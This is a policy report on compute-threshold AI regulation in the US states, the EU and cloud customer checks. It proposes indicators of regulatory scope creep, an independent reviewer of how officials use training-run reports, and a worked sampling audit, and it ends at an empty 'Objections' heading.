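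In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. In September 2024 it proposed requiring regular reports from companies that were training models above the threshold or acquiring very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, and neither proposal appears to have become a final rule. But the cloud proposal rested partly on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, so a legal basis for some customer checks survived.

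Biden's administration issued one more compute rule in its last days, the AI Diffusion Framework, which placed requirements on models above 10²⁶ FLOP as part of its controls on exporting chips and models. Kumar and Manning point out that the Commerce Department could move this threshold too. In May 2025, the department announced that it would rescind the framework, just before companies had to comply with most of it.

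As of December 2026, no federal rule appears to require companies to report large training runs, or cloud providers to check customers because they train AI. The three state laws don't require this of cloud providers either. Cloud oversight remains mostly a proposal in the United States, although the department could revive its customer checks. The federal rules disappeared because of a change of president, so their disappearance does not count as restraint by a reviewer.

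Trump also signed an order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. New York still completed its law in March 2026, and Illinois later passed SB 315.

### Who checks the companies and who checks the government

Politicians can describe a compute rule as "independently reviewed" even when nobody is reviewing the government. The claim could refer to an audit of companies, a review of whether the threshold is up to date, or a review of how officials use their powers, and each needs different evidence.

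Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has followed the rules on safety plans and transparency reports. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. Auditors can see unredacted documents, though a developer may require them to read the documents on its premises and forbid them to copy anything. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted report, and sends the redacted report to the state. Failing to have an audit can cost a developer up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

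These requirements are serious, but the auditor examines the company and has no authority to examine the state. Glenn Fine's work on National Security Letters was valuable because he audited the FBI, whereas an Illinois auditor is closer to someone checking whether a phone company kept proper records.

Suppose a developer's incident report to the Illinois agency names a customer, and the agency passes the report to police who are investigating that customer for an unrelated fraud. The developer's auditor would find nothing wrong with its safety plan, and a review of the threshold might conclude that 10²⁶ operations still identifies the largest models. Only someone with access to the agency's files would discover that officials had used a safety report in a fraud case. The transfer might be lawful, because the agency may send incident reports to other appropriate state agencies after considering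 risks such as the exposure of trade secrets.

All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. This is reasonable, since a report could reveal a security weakness, but it makes outside scrutiny of the agencies much harder. The agencies' yearly reports must include anonymised, combined information about incidents, but none of the laws requires an agency to publish how often it shared a report, with whom or for what purpose.

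No current compute regime has a dedicated reviewer, outside the body that enforces it, with a duty to examine how the government uses its powers. The EU comes closest, because the Commission's 2031 assessment of enforcement could cover how the AI Office requested information, designated models and imposed fines. But the AI Office is part of the Commission, so the Commission would be assessing itself, six years after the duties began. The European Court of Auditors or the European Ombudsman could review this earlier, but Article 112 doesn't require either to do so.

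### How many models will pass a fixed threshold

In April 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how many models would exceed fixed compute thresholds by 2028. They first projected the total computing power available for AI, assuming it would grow about 4.1 times a year. This rate was a weighted average of past growth in training compute (6.3 times a year) and a lower estimate from the *AI 2027* project (3.4 times), which they trusted more. They then assumed that developers would use 40% of the total compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

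The last step was to divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest one. Kumar and Manning assumed that the pattern of 2017 to 2023 would continue, let the largest model's share vary between 5% and 50%, and ran the calculation 1,000 times. The table gives the median result and, in brackets, the range that contained 90% of the results.

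| Year | Total above 10²⁵ FLOP | Total above 10²⁶ FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two columns of results are running totals, while the last counts only each year's new models, so comparing them directly exaggerates the difference. Subtracting one year's median from the next gives roughly 34 new models above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2028, compared with 15 near the frontier. The gap is still large and grows each year.

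The forecast could be too low because its database, from the research group Epoch AI, includes only notable models and so misses some smaller ones. It also leaves out companies that modify someone else's model, which might fall under a rule too. It could be too high because it includes models released only in China, where neither EU nor American rules would apply, and image and video generators that the AI Act may not cover. When Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023, every actual count fell within the predicted range. This is only partly reassuring, because they had fitted the method to data that included those years.

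The forecast also counts models rather than companies. If ten companies each release eight models above 10²⁶ FLOP, the total is 80 models, but a state has only ten developers to supervise. For the American state laws, the number of developers with revenue above $500 million will matter more than the number of models.

### Updating a threshold can widen it

Kumar and Manning warn that the growing number of models covered by the rules could overwhelm regulators and burden too many developers. They suggest giving regulators more staff and easing the duties for less risky models, or exempting some models. Legislators could also tie the compute threshold to the largest training run so far, which would keep the number of newly covered models fairly steady.

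A moving threshold has a serious weakness if the danger comes from what a model can do rather than how its size ranks against others. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon doesn't become safer because a competitor has trained a larger one. A moving threshold would also make it harder for companies to plan. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest completed run, and that run used 10²⁷ FLOP. If a developer starts a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the rule covers it. But if a competitor completes a run of 5 × 10²⁷ before the developer finishes, the threshold rises to 5 × 10²⁶ and the rule no longer covers the developer's run. California's department would have to weigh a moving threshold against the law's preference for simple tests that companies can apply before training.

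Raising a fixed threshold now and then avoids some of these problems, but a regulator that can raise it can usually lower it too. Kumar and Manning note that the EU can move its threshold in both directions. Computing is getting cheaper, which is a reason to raise the threshold, and algorithms are improving, which is a reason to lower it, so a regulator can find genuine technical support for either change.

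Leaving the threshold unchanged also widens the rule's coverage over time, as the forecast shows. The states have accepted that wider coverage in return for a public vote on any change to the threshold. The EU can act faster, but if the Commission lowers its threshold, the wider rule takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

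## Indicators that a compute rule is spreading

The compute laws in force do not require officials to publish the figures a reviewer would need to notice scope creep early. The seven indicators below are this report's own synthesis. They are untested as a set, though researchers have published measures close to the first two.

| Indicator | How to calculate it | Route of scope creep |
|---|---|---|
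| Threshold gap | log₁₀(largest training run ÷ threshold) | A fixed threshold catches more |
| Frontier share | Covered models within a factor of ten of the largest run ÷ all covered models | A fixed threshold catches more |
| Off-purpose share | Uses or disclosures of reported data outside the stated purpose ÷ all uses | Wider reading of the law |
| Agencies with access | Number of public bodies that can see the reports | More frequent use |
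| Smallest covered entity | Yearly revenue of the smallest company with duties under the rule | Wider reading of the law |
| Amendments | Widening and narrowing changes, counted separately | Open amendment |
| Copied triggers | Other laws that use the same threshold or definition | Copying |

More frequent use also appears in the total number of uses, which officials have to count anyway to calculate the off-purpose share.

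### Distance from the frontier

The threshold gap is the number of factors of ten by which the largest training run exceeds the threshold. It is 0 if the run only just reaches the threshold, 2 if the run is 100 times larger, and negative if no model has reached the threshold. Kumar and Manning list Google's Gemini Ultra as the largest model of 2023, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The gap at the end of that year was therefore −0.3 for the 10²⁶ threshold in President Biden's order, and 0.7 for the 10²⁵ threshold that the EU was about to adopt.

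Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, distinguish thresholds set above, at and below the compute used for current frontier models. Those above the frontier may miss dangerous models, while those below it are the most likely to burden harmless ones. As training compute grows, a fixed threshold moves from above the frontier to below it without any amendment. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the compute behind leading language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, which adds 0.7 orders of magnitude a year to the gap between the frontier and a fixed threshold. Data center capacity is growing too. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one site could complete that many runs each month. GPT-4's training compute had probably passed the EU's threshold.

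The frontier share shows whether a rule still mainly covers the most compute-intensive models. Its factor of ten comes from the moving thresholds that Kumar and Manning studied. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) also counts models that used more than 10% of the compute of the largest training run. That group has grown by about 11% a year since 2010, compared with about 18% for all notable models whose compute Epoch could estimate.

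The factor of ten is arbitrary. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts also put six to eight new models a year within a factor of about three of the largest run, and 20 to 24 within a factor of about 30. These counts stay about as steady as the one for a factor of ten, so a reviewer could choose any of the three bands but should use the same one in every report. A ranking would give different results, because it ignores how close the models are in size. Epoch AI's *Overview* defines frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute at release, so an eleventh model could be left out even if it was almost as large as the leader.

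### A worked example

A hypothetical law covers every model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and lets officials designate smaller ones, as the European Commission can. When the law takes effect, it covers 12 models. Nine are above the threshold, and officials have designated the other three, each trained with less than 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| | At the start | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
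| Largest training run | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Threshold gap | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Covered models | 12 | 60 |
| Covered models near the frontier | 9 | 15 |
| Frontier share | 75% | 25% |

The largest run starts at five times the threshold, and log₁₀(5) is 0.7. Fivefold growth each year for two years multiplies it by 25, to 125 times the threshold, and log₁₀(125) is 2.1.

The frontier share starts at 75% rather than 100% only because of the three designated models. At that point a model is near the frontier if it used at least 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so every model above the threshold qualifies. As long as the gap is below 1, a share below 100% means that smaller models came under the law by some route other than the threshold, such as designation or a generous reading of the definition.

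Two years later, a model needs at least 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP to count as near the frontier, and 45 of the 60 covered models fall below that. Suppose officials have designated two more small models. Five of the 45 are covered because officials designated them, and the other 40 because the rule's threshold did not rise. Most of this growth therefore came from cheaper computing, and a reviewer would be wrong to blame it on ambitious officials.

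Part of the fall also comes from old models staying on the list. All nine of the original frontier models are now far behind the frontier. If none of the first 12 models has left the list, the law covers 48 more models than it did at first, of which 15 (31%) are near the frontier. A reviewer should publish this figure too, because an old model may require little extra work from its developer, while a new one creates new duties.

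The gap also depends on the assumed growth rate. Epoch AI found that longer training runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. With threefold growth, the gap after two years would be 1.7.

### Why a low frontier share does not prove overreach

In the example, the 45 models behind the frontier might all be as dangerous as the ones that originally worried legislators. The frontier share is based only on compute, so it cannot be used to tell whether they are.

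The figure's meaning depends partly on the law's stated purpose. California's definitions are meant to cover frontier models, so a share of 25% would be good evidence that the definitions no longer fit. If a law is instead meant to cover models that could help someone carry out a major cyberattack, a reviewer would need tests of what the 45 models can do.

Smaller training runs can also produce more capable models as training becomes more efficient. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes training a small model on the outputs of a large one as a way to get comparable abilities with substantially less compute, possibly below a legal threshold.

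Using a lot of computation to run a model can have a similar effect. A model that works on a problem for hours, or tries many answers and keeps the best, may do things that one would not predict from its training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that the threshold rules it compared attached no duty to this kind of computation. Such computation is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity of AI chips to run agents (models that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

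Lowering a threshold to catch such models could be justified even though it would reduce the frontier share. However, *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute needed for several harmful campaigns with the compute used by ordinary academic and business projects, and concluded that thresholds low enough to block the campaigns would also disrupt many of the legitimate projects.

Heim and Koessler would consider raising a threshold if the models it covers turned out to pose little risk, or if society adapted to them. Cheaper hardware is a weaker reason, because the models above the threshold are as risky as before and more companies can train them. A regulator who raises the threshold to save those companies money should say openly that it is accepting more risk.

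### What officials do with the reports

The first two indicators describe who the law covers, but a rule can also spread while the list of models stays the same. Suppose officials use companies' incident reports 200 times in a year. In 180 cases, they are checking for catastrophic risks, which is the law's stated purpose. In the other 20, they pass a report to tax inspectors or to police investigating a fraud. The off-purpose share is 10%. This indicator measures departure from the law's purpose, so it counts all 20 disclosures even if they are lawful.

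The nearest published proposal, *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), concerns AI agents rather than compute. It describes a design for China in which authorities could trace the person behind an agent. To keep tracing from becoming routine surveillance, it recommends publishing the total number of traces, along with independent oversight and periodic review. The totals would show that tracing had become common, but not what officials were using it for. The FBI's search counts were ambiguous for the same reason.

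Officials could keep the off-purpose share close to zero by describing the purpose broadly, because almost any use of a report serves "public safety". The reviewer should therefore use the purpose stated in the statute and its findings at the time of adoption. Someone other than the official who used the report should classify the use.

Even an accurate share can miss a change in how a regulator uses reports. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) describes systems that both support and control people, with the balance shifting while the official purpose stays the same. A compute regulator might similarly begin by using reports to help developers fix weaknesses and later use most of them to prepare fines. Both uses serve the law's purpose, so the change would be visible only if the regulator published a breakdown of how it uses reports.

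A reviewer could measure each agency's unnecessary access month by month, using a method from computer security. *CreepScope* (2026) measures the excess permissions of AI agents that use software tools. At each step, it counts the permissions an agent holds but does not need, and separates those the agent once needed from those it never needed. Suppose one agency needs access from January to March to investigate an incident but keeps it until December, and another has access all year without ever needing it. The first has nine months of unnecessary access and the second has 12. A simple count of agencies with access is easy to publish, but it would stay at two all year because it leaves out how long each agency needed access.

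### Smaller companies, amendments and copies

The size of the smallest covered entity is most useful for detecting when officials have begun to read the law more broadly. If a company with ten employees now has to file reports even though the definition has not changed, the reviewer can ask which official decided this. For cloud oversight, the equivalent measure is the size of the smallest provider that must check its customers. Heim and Koessler, who are generally reluctant to base duties on compute alone, defend customer checks because the checks would affect only a handful of large providers. That reason would no longer apply if the rule covered regional web hosts.

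One unusual company can determine this indicator, so the reviewer should also publish the 10th percentile of covered companies' size. A company's revenue should include its affiliates' revenue, as it does in the American state laws. Otherwise a subsidiary that a large developer set up to train one model would look like a start-up.

Amendments are easy to find but harder to count fairly, because one Act can change a rule in opposite directions. The 2024 renewal of Section 702, for example, added safeguards but also expanded the definition of the companies that must help with surveillance. A reviewer should therefore count each change separately, including those made through regulations, the Commission's delegated acts and official guidance. The reviewer should also estimate how many companies each change adds or removes, because otherwise a minor correction would count the same as a tenfold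 cut in the threshold.

A text search will find laws that copy the threshold word for word but miss those that borrow the idea and change the number. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026) suggests software that compares the meaning of texts could reveal hidden relationships between agencies' rules. People would still have to read the results. New York and Illinois both copied California's definitions, but all three laws deal with catastrophic risks, so this is closer to coordination than to scope creep. A tax or immigration law that used the same trigger would be much more concerning.

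### Missing compute estimates

The threshold gap depends on the size of the largest training run, which developers often keep secret. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how its researchers estimate a run's compute when the developer publishes no figure. They may multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and the share of that speed the chips probably reached. They may also calculate the number of operations from the size of the model and its training data, or compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute they know.

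Epoch gives each estimate a 90% range, which is a factor of three either way for a "confident" estimate, ten for a "likely" one and 31 for a "speculative" one. The law fixes the threshold exactly, so the gap could be off by about 0.5, 1 or 1.5 respectively. If both of the largest runs in the worked example were speculative estimates, the first gap could be anywhere from −0.8 to 2.2 and the second from 0.6 to 3.6. These ranges overlap so much that the estimates alone might not show that the gap had grown.

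This problem affects real models. Epoch AI rates its compute figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as speculative and thinks the model probably used between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a range that includes California's threshold. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that some people put the largest run by Elon Musk's xAI at 10²⁷ FLOP and others nearer 10²⁶. The gap for a 10²⁶ threshold would be 1 or 0, depending on which estimate was right. Transformer also reports Epoch's finding that GPT-5 used less compute in its main training run than the model before it. The indicator should therefore use the largest run so far, because one based on the newest flagship model could fall even if the largest run hadn't changed.

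Public data also distort the frontier share. Epoch's 2025 report says that at least 324 models had probably passed 10²³ FLOP, but only 84 of them were both notable and had specific compute estimates. Small models are the most likely to be missing, so for a threshold well below the frontier, a share based on this database would be too high and make the rule look better targeted than it was. Leading developers have also begun publishing fewer details of their training.

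Estimates of a company's total computing capacity can partly fill the gap. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents such estimates for five leading developers. Total capacity limits how large a run can be, but a company also uses its chips for experiments and serving customers, so the largest run could be far below that limit.

A regulator could get better figures by asking the developers. In the EU, they must already notify the Commission within two weeks when a model passes the threshold. The Commission could collect the compute figure for each model and publish the gap rounded to the nearest half, which would show the trend without giving competitors exact numbers. It would have to specify what counts as training compute, because Heim and Koessler found no standard method for measuring it. The details matter for a model just above or below the threshold. Heim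 and Koessler think they matter little when compute is growing about fourfold a year, which is true of the long-term trend.

### Gaming the measures

Both companies and officials could influence the indicators. Epoch counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because the company built R1 by training V3 further. If a regulator counted every such variant separately, a developer could raise the frontier share by registering five versions of its largest model, or lower it by registering many versions of a small one. Counting each main training run once would prevent most of this manipulation, though some variants may be important enough to list separately.

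Officials could reduce the off-purpose share by logging more routine uses. If 20 of 200 uses are off-purpose, the share is 10%. If the agency starts counting 1,800 automatic checks as uses, the share falls to 1%, although there are still 20 off-purpose uses. Publishing the off-purpose and total counts with the percentage makes this easy to see. Officials who describe a report over the phone and never log the disclosure are harder to detect, as are several agencies that share one account. To find these cases, a reviewer would have to compare the log with a sample of case files, as the inspector general's auditors did at the FBI.

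### Warning levels

Legislators could set a warning level for each indicator before the first figures arrive, so that nobody can choose a level to suit the results. The levels below are illustrative judgements, not findings.

| Indicator | Level that starts an inquiry | What the inquiry should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold gap | Above 1 | Do models far behind the frontier still pose the danger the law addresses? |
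| Frontier share | Below 50% | Did the threshold, a designation or a new reading bring in the others? |
| Off-purpose share | Above 5% | Who approved these uses, and under what authority? |
| Agencies with access | Any new agency, or access six months after the last justified use | Why does the agency need the reports? |
| Smallest covered entity | Smaller than any company legislators said they meant to cover | Is the cost reasonable for the risk? |
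| Amendments | Two widening changes in a row | Did anyone evaluate the existing rule first? |
| Copied triggers | Any copy in a law with a different purpose | Does the threshold make sense there? |

When the gap passes 1, a fixed threshold begins to cover models less than a tenth the size of the largest. In the worked example, this would happen after about five months. A legislature that wanted a later inquiry could wait until the frontier share had also fallen below 50%.

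Crossing a warning level should not repeal the rule automatically. The errors in public estimates are so large that a rule could lapse because a researcher had overestimated one training run. Automatic repeal would also give companies a strong reason to manipulate the figures, for example by registering dozens of small variants, and it could remove a duty just as better algorithms were making smaller models dangerous. A central estimate above the warning level is enough to start an inquiry, because an unnecessary one only takes some staff time. Before legislators narrow or repeal the rule, they should have the developers' own compute figures and evidence of what the models can do.

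## Designing an independent reviewer for compute reporting and cloud oversight

Someone has to collect the figures behind these indicators and make officials explain them. Published proposals for AI oversight are mostly about other jobs, such as testing models or supervising companies, and less about who should check the officials who run a compute rule.

Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues make the closest proposal in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They want regulators to review compute thresholds, the methods for detecting violations, and whether the rules are achieving their goals at least once a year. They would have statutes limit what information regulators can request and whom the rules cover. They also suggest internal inspectors general, advisory boards and public reports. These safeguards are sensible, but several would operate inside the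 regulator, and the proposal does not explain in detail how they would work.

Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* proposes an authority, modelled on the American privacy board, that would review the AI systems security agencies use, not the reports companies file. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy discuss a body that would test models before release. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) want AI companies to accept an independent supervisor who can stop a system.

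An independent reviewer would be more useful if regulators were stronger. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) rates regulators highest when they can make rules, investigate and enforce the law themselves. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* warns that supervisors hold real power, sometimes with limited accountability, but still favours supervision because no other approach would manage the risks while keeping the benefits.

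The design below is an inference from the British, Australian, American and European cases, and nobody has tried it on a compute rule. Suppose a country requires cloud providers to verify the identity of customers who rent large clusters of AI chips, and to report anyone who appears to be training a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule allows officials to use these records only to prevent catastrophic harm. Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a similar scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, and listed as an advantage that providers could later help enforce other AI rules. That would also make the scheme easy to extend, which is a good reason to appoint a reviewer from the start.

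### Who holds the post

A legislative committee with members from several parties could appoint the reviewer from a list drawn up by an outside panel, so that ministers do not control the choice. Limiting the reviewer to a single six-year term would remove the temptation to please anyone to win reappointment, but it would also mean losing an experienced person. A long term does not guarantee long service. Just Security found that only one member of the American privacy board had served a full six years and that most had stayed for about three. It suggests that part-time work may have contributed to this, so the reviewer's job should be full-time.

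The law should state the grounds for removing the reviewer, such as serious misconduct, and require a vote of the legislature. Congress left removal out of the privacy board's statute, and the resulting lawsuit has lasted through much of the dismissed members' terms. Even explicit protection might fail in the United States if the reviewer belonged to the executive branch, because of the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Congress could instead place the reviewer in the legislative branch, alongside its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office. Executive agencies might then be less willing to hand over secret files.

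Experts disagree about whether the independent reviewer should be one person or several. A committee report from the Parliament of Australia (2008) recommended three reviewers with staggered terms, but the 2010 Act created a single Monitor. In Britain, the coalition government at first planned to replace the Independent Reviewer with a board, as Just Security's *UK Government Proposes Creation of its own Privacy and Civil Liberties (Oversight)* reported. Anderson preferred one reviewer with good support staff. He thought a panel might produce bland compromises, struggle to take a firm position at short notice and put off strong candidates.

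The American board's dissents are the best argument against a single reviewer, because they show readers where people with the same secret evidence disagreed. But the board has lacked a quorum for almost half its existence, so a single reviewer is the safer choice, with two or three advisers who can publish their disagreements in the report. The reviewer's personal opinions would still have a lot of influence, as Hall's did when he supported the ban on Palestine Action.

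A cheaper option is to give the work to an existing inspector general. The investigation of exigent letters shows how much an inspector general can find. But an inspector general normally oversees one department, which makes it harder to follow a record that officials pass to another department. Inspectors general also tend to examine whether officials obeyed the rules, not whether they still need the power. A legislature that won't pay for a new reviewer should at least order an audit by a fixed date.

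The law should provide for vacancies, since Australia passed two major security laws while its reviewer's post was empty. The legislature should appoint a deputy along with the reviewer, and the deputy should take over automatically if the reviewer's post becomes vacant. If both posts have been empty for 90 days, officials should lose the power to widen the compute rule by regulation until one is filled. Opponents could then block appointments to stop the rule from growing, but the damage would be limited because companies' existing duties would continue and the legislature could still widen it by passing an Act.

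### What the reviewer may examine

Hall had no remit over the terrorism offences that Parliament copied into immigration law. Anderson had asked for a remit that included any other law so far as it related to counter-terrorism or national security law, wording he took from Australia. The government refused, arguing that this would make the boundaries of the job uncertain and set "an unhelpful precedent".

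A compute law allows a clearer boundary. The remit could cover the law itself and any other rule that uses its threshold, its definitions or the records companies supply under it. The 10²⁶ threshold in President Biden's 2023 reporting order reappeared in his January 2025 export controls. A reviewer with this remit could have asked whether a number chosen for reporting also made sense for exports. To keep the job manageable, the reviewer would examine only the borrowed part of another law. The remit should also include close copies, or legislators could avoid review by changing the number slightly.

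The reviewer should also choose what to investigate. When ministers asked Anderson to review deportations that relied on promises of good treatment, they did not consult him on the terms of reference. The legal reform group JUSTICE complained that the terms were meant only to make the policy easier to administer, and Anderson thought this criticism was just slightly unfair.

In Counsel's *To review or monitor terror laws*, Hall noted that legislation contains little about his role. He relied on cooperation, which cloud providers have less reason to offer than the Home Office does. A compute reviewer should therefore have the Australian Monitor's power to demand records from companies as well as officials. A company could ask a judge to limit an excessive demand.

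The reviewer could look for unreported training runs, much as Fine's auditors looked for uncounted letters at the FBI, without seeing anyone's model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) explains that providers already keep technical data for billing and for managing their equipment. The chip-hours, chip type and networking shown in these records can help identify a large training run without anyone reading the customer's code.

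Billing records are less reliable when the provider and the developer are the same company or have close financial ties. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites Google as a company that is both, and Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic as pairs with close ties. It warns that such companies have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. In these cases, the reviewer should compare the billing data with independent evidence, such as electricity use or chip purchases.

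A reviewer who handles secret material needs staff with security clearance, which takes time to get. After the 2015 election, the British government gave Anderson an extra £50,000 for advisers, but the two he added were not cleared until 2016. The legislature should therefore choose a reviewer several months before the term begins.

Technical staff will be harder to find. At the end of 2023 the American privacy board had 25 staff, and Just Security could identify only one of them as a technologist. Its budget that year was $12.3 million, compared with $149 million for the Justice Department's inspector general. A compute reviewer has a much narrower subject and might manage with ten people, including engineers who can read cluster records, a statistician and experienced investigators. The engineers would have to earn more than ordinary civil servants. Some would come from companies the rule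 covers, and they should not work on their former employers' records.

### From findings to decisions

Anderson thought independent review was radical because it combined independence, full access to secrets and prompt publication. Hall's reports show how easily prompt publication can fail when a minister controls the date. A compute reviewer should send the government a finished report and publish it 30 days later. During that time, officials could ask a judge with security clearance to remove a passage. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that secrecy may cover the content of AI companies' decision records but never their existence. The published report should likewise mark each missing passage and give the reason for its removal. The 30-day delay would be a minor drawback, though a judge might sometimes let through a detail that later proves harmful.

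The government should have to accept or reject each recommendation, in whole or in part, within 90 days. It would have to give reasons and name an official and a date for any action. A reply of "noted", which the Australian government gave to most of Blight's proposals on cyber powers, would not count. If the reviewer supports a power only on certain conditions, the government should address the support and the conditions together. A minister who needs more time may reject a recommendation just to meet the deadline.

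The reviewer should then check what officials did in response. After the terrorist attacks of 2017, MI5 and the police reviewed their own handling of intelligence while Anderson tested their drafts. The reviews produced 126 recommendations, and the Home Secretary asked Anderson to report on how the agencies carried them out. Anderson thought the agencies were more committed to the changes because they had proposed them themselves. A compute reviewer could likewise ask the regulator to suggest its own remedy before the report is final.

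Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that warning people or publishing a report does not amount to control. By that standard, the reviewers in Britain, Australia and the United States did not exercise control. But a reviewer with a veto would later have to judge decisions he had allowed. In the United States, a veto would also weaken the office's claim to the possible exception in *Slaughter*. It would be better to let the reviewer ask a court to suspend a particular use of the records.

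Expiry dates put more pressure on governments than reports do, although Australia extended ASIO's questioning powers six times and Congress let Section 702 lapse. A compute law could set expiry dates only for officials' discretionary powers, such as sharing records with other agencies. Companies' basic duty to report would continue, so the regulator would still learn about large training runs if the legislature missed a vote. The legislature would vote on renewing the discretionary powers every four years, at least 60 days after the reviewer had reported on them. If the report was late, the vote would go ahead without it, so that the reviewer could not end a power by delay. A government with a secure majority could still renew every power without reading the report.

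### The questions for each year

A fixed list makes reports comparable and stops a reviewer from quietly dropping an awkward subject. The reviewer should answer these questions every year, even if the answer is one line:

1. Is the power still needed? What did officials learn from the records that they could not have learned from public sources or by asking the company?
2. Did anyone use the records outside the purpose stated in the law, even lawfully?
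3. Does the threshold still identify the training runs that worried legislators, and which dangerous ones does it miss?
4. Have officials adopted a new interpretation of the law, including in confidential legal advice?
5. Who has access to the records, and when did each agency last need it?
6. Which other laws have borrowed the threshold, the definitions or the data?
7. What did the rule cost the smallest companies it covered, and did any customers give up lawful work because of it?
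8. What happened to earlier recommendations, and which plans did officials change or drop after the reviewer questioned them?

The first question, whether the reports were useful, is the hardest to answer. If a developer announces a new model a week after its provider reports the training run, the report may have added almost nothing. A report that led officials to a customer using a false identity was probably worth having. The cloud regulator should note the reason and the result whenever an official uses a record, to avoid the gaps in Europe's evidence on phone records.

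For the third question, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a threshold as a filter that should trigger further scrutiny. A reviewer could count how many reports led officials to look more closely at a model. If none did for several years, the reviewer would have to find out whether the models were harmless or the regulator was not doing its job.

The last question addresses a weakness in the evidence about existing reviewers, which is that few records exist of what they achieve in private. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions changed after a challenge the most informative measure of control inside a company. If a reviewer recorded each such change when it happened and attached the original plan, blocked expansions would be much easier to verify.

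### One year under the imagined law

In the example, the regulator received 30 reports of large training runs last year. Its staff and other agencies used customers' records much more often.

| Month | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January | The reviewer asks the regulator for its log of uses, its legal advice and a list of everyone with access, and asks providers for billing data on every workload above half the threshold | The log contains 2,400 uses |
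| February | Staff compare the billing data with the regulator's reports | They find 33 large runs. Two reports were late, and one customer had changed providers halfway through a run |
| March and April | Staff read all the reports and 60 randomly chosen uses, including the files of agencies that received records | Four uses were outside the law's purpose: three by tax inspectors and one by immigration officials |
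| May | The regulator checks the facts, and the 30 days for objections begin | It corrects two figures, and a judge removes one passage |
| June | The reviewer publishes the report | It makes three recommendations |
| September | The government replies | It accepts two and rejects one |

The reviewer recommends banning the sharing of records with tax and immigration officials, and requiring providers to ask whether a customer began its run elsewhere. The government accepts both recommendations and names the officials responsible. It rejects a proposal to delete customer records after two years instead of five, because investigators might need older ones after an attack. The next January, the reviewer asks how often anyone used a record more than two years old. If nobody has, the government will have a weaker case for keeping records for five years.

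### What 60 files can show

If officials misused 5% of a large set of records, a random sample of 60 would include at least one misused record about 95% of the time. The chance that the sample would include none is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%.

| Share of records misused | Chance that 60 include at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 2% | 70% | 149 |
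| 1% | 45% | 299 |

A sample of 60 files would be about as informative for 240,000 uses as for 2,400, because the size of the full set hardly matters once it is large. A small office can therefore check a busy regulator. But finding no misuse in the sample would show only that misuse was probably below 5% of uses.

The calculation also assumes that a reader can recognise misuse from the file. If an official wrote "safety check" on a search he ran for a tax inspector, the file might look fine. If readers could spot only half the misuse, the chance of finding any at the 5% rate would fall from 95% to 78%. Interviewing the officials responsible for some of the chosen files would help detect such cases.

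Four cases in 60 give an estimate of 6.7%, or 160 of the 2,400 uses. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 16%, or roughly 45 to 390 uses. The reviewer could not be sure that the true share was above the 5% warning level suggested earlier, but would still have enough reason to ask who approved the four cases.

Random sampling works less well when misuse is concentrated. Suppose one agency accounts for 40 of the 2,400 uses and misused the records every time. A random sample of 60 would miss that agency more than a third of the time. The reviewer should read some files from every agency in addition to the random sample. The staff in the example also search the files of agencies that received records to find uses that nobody logged.

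### Objections

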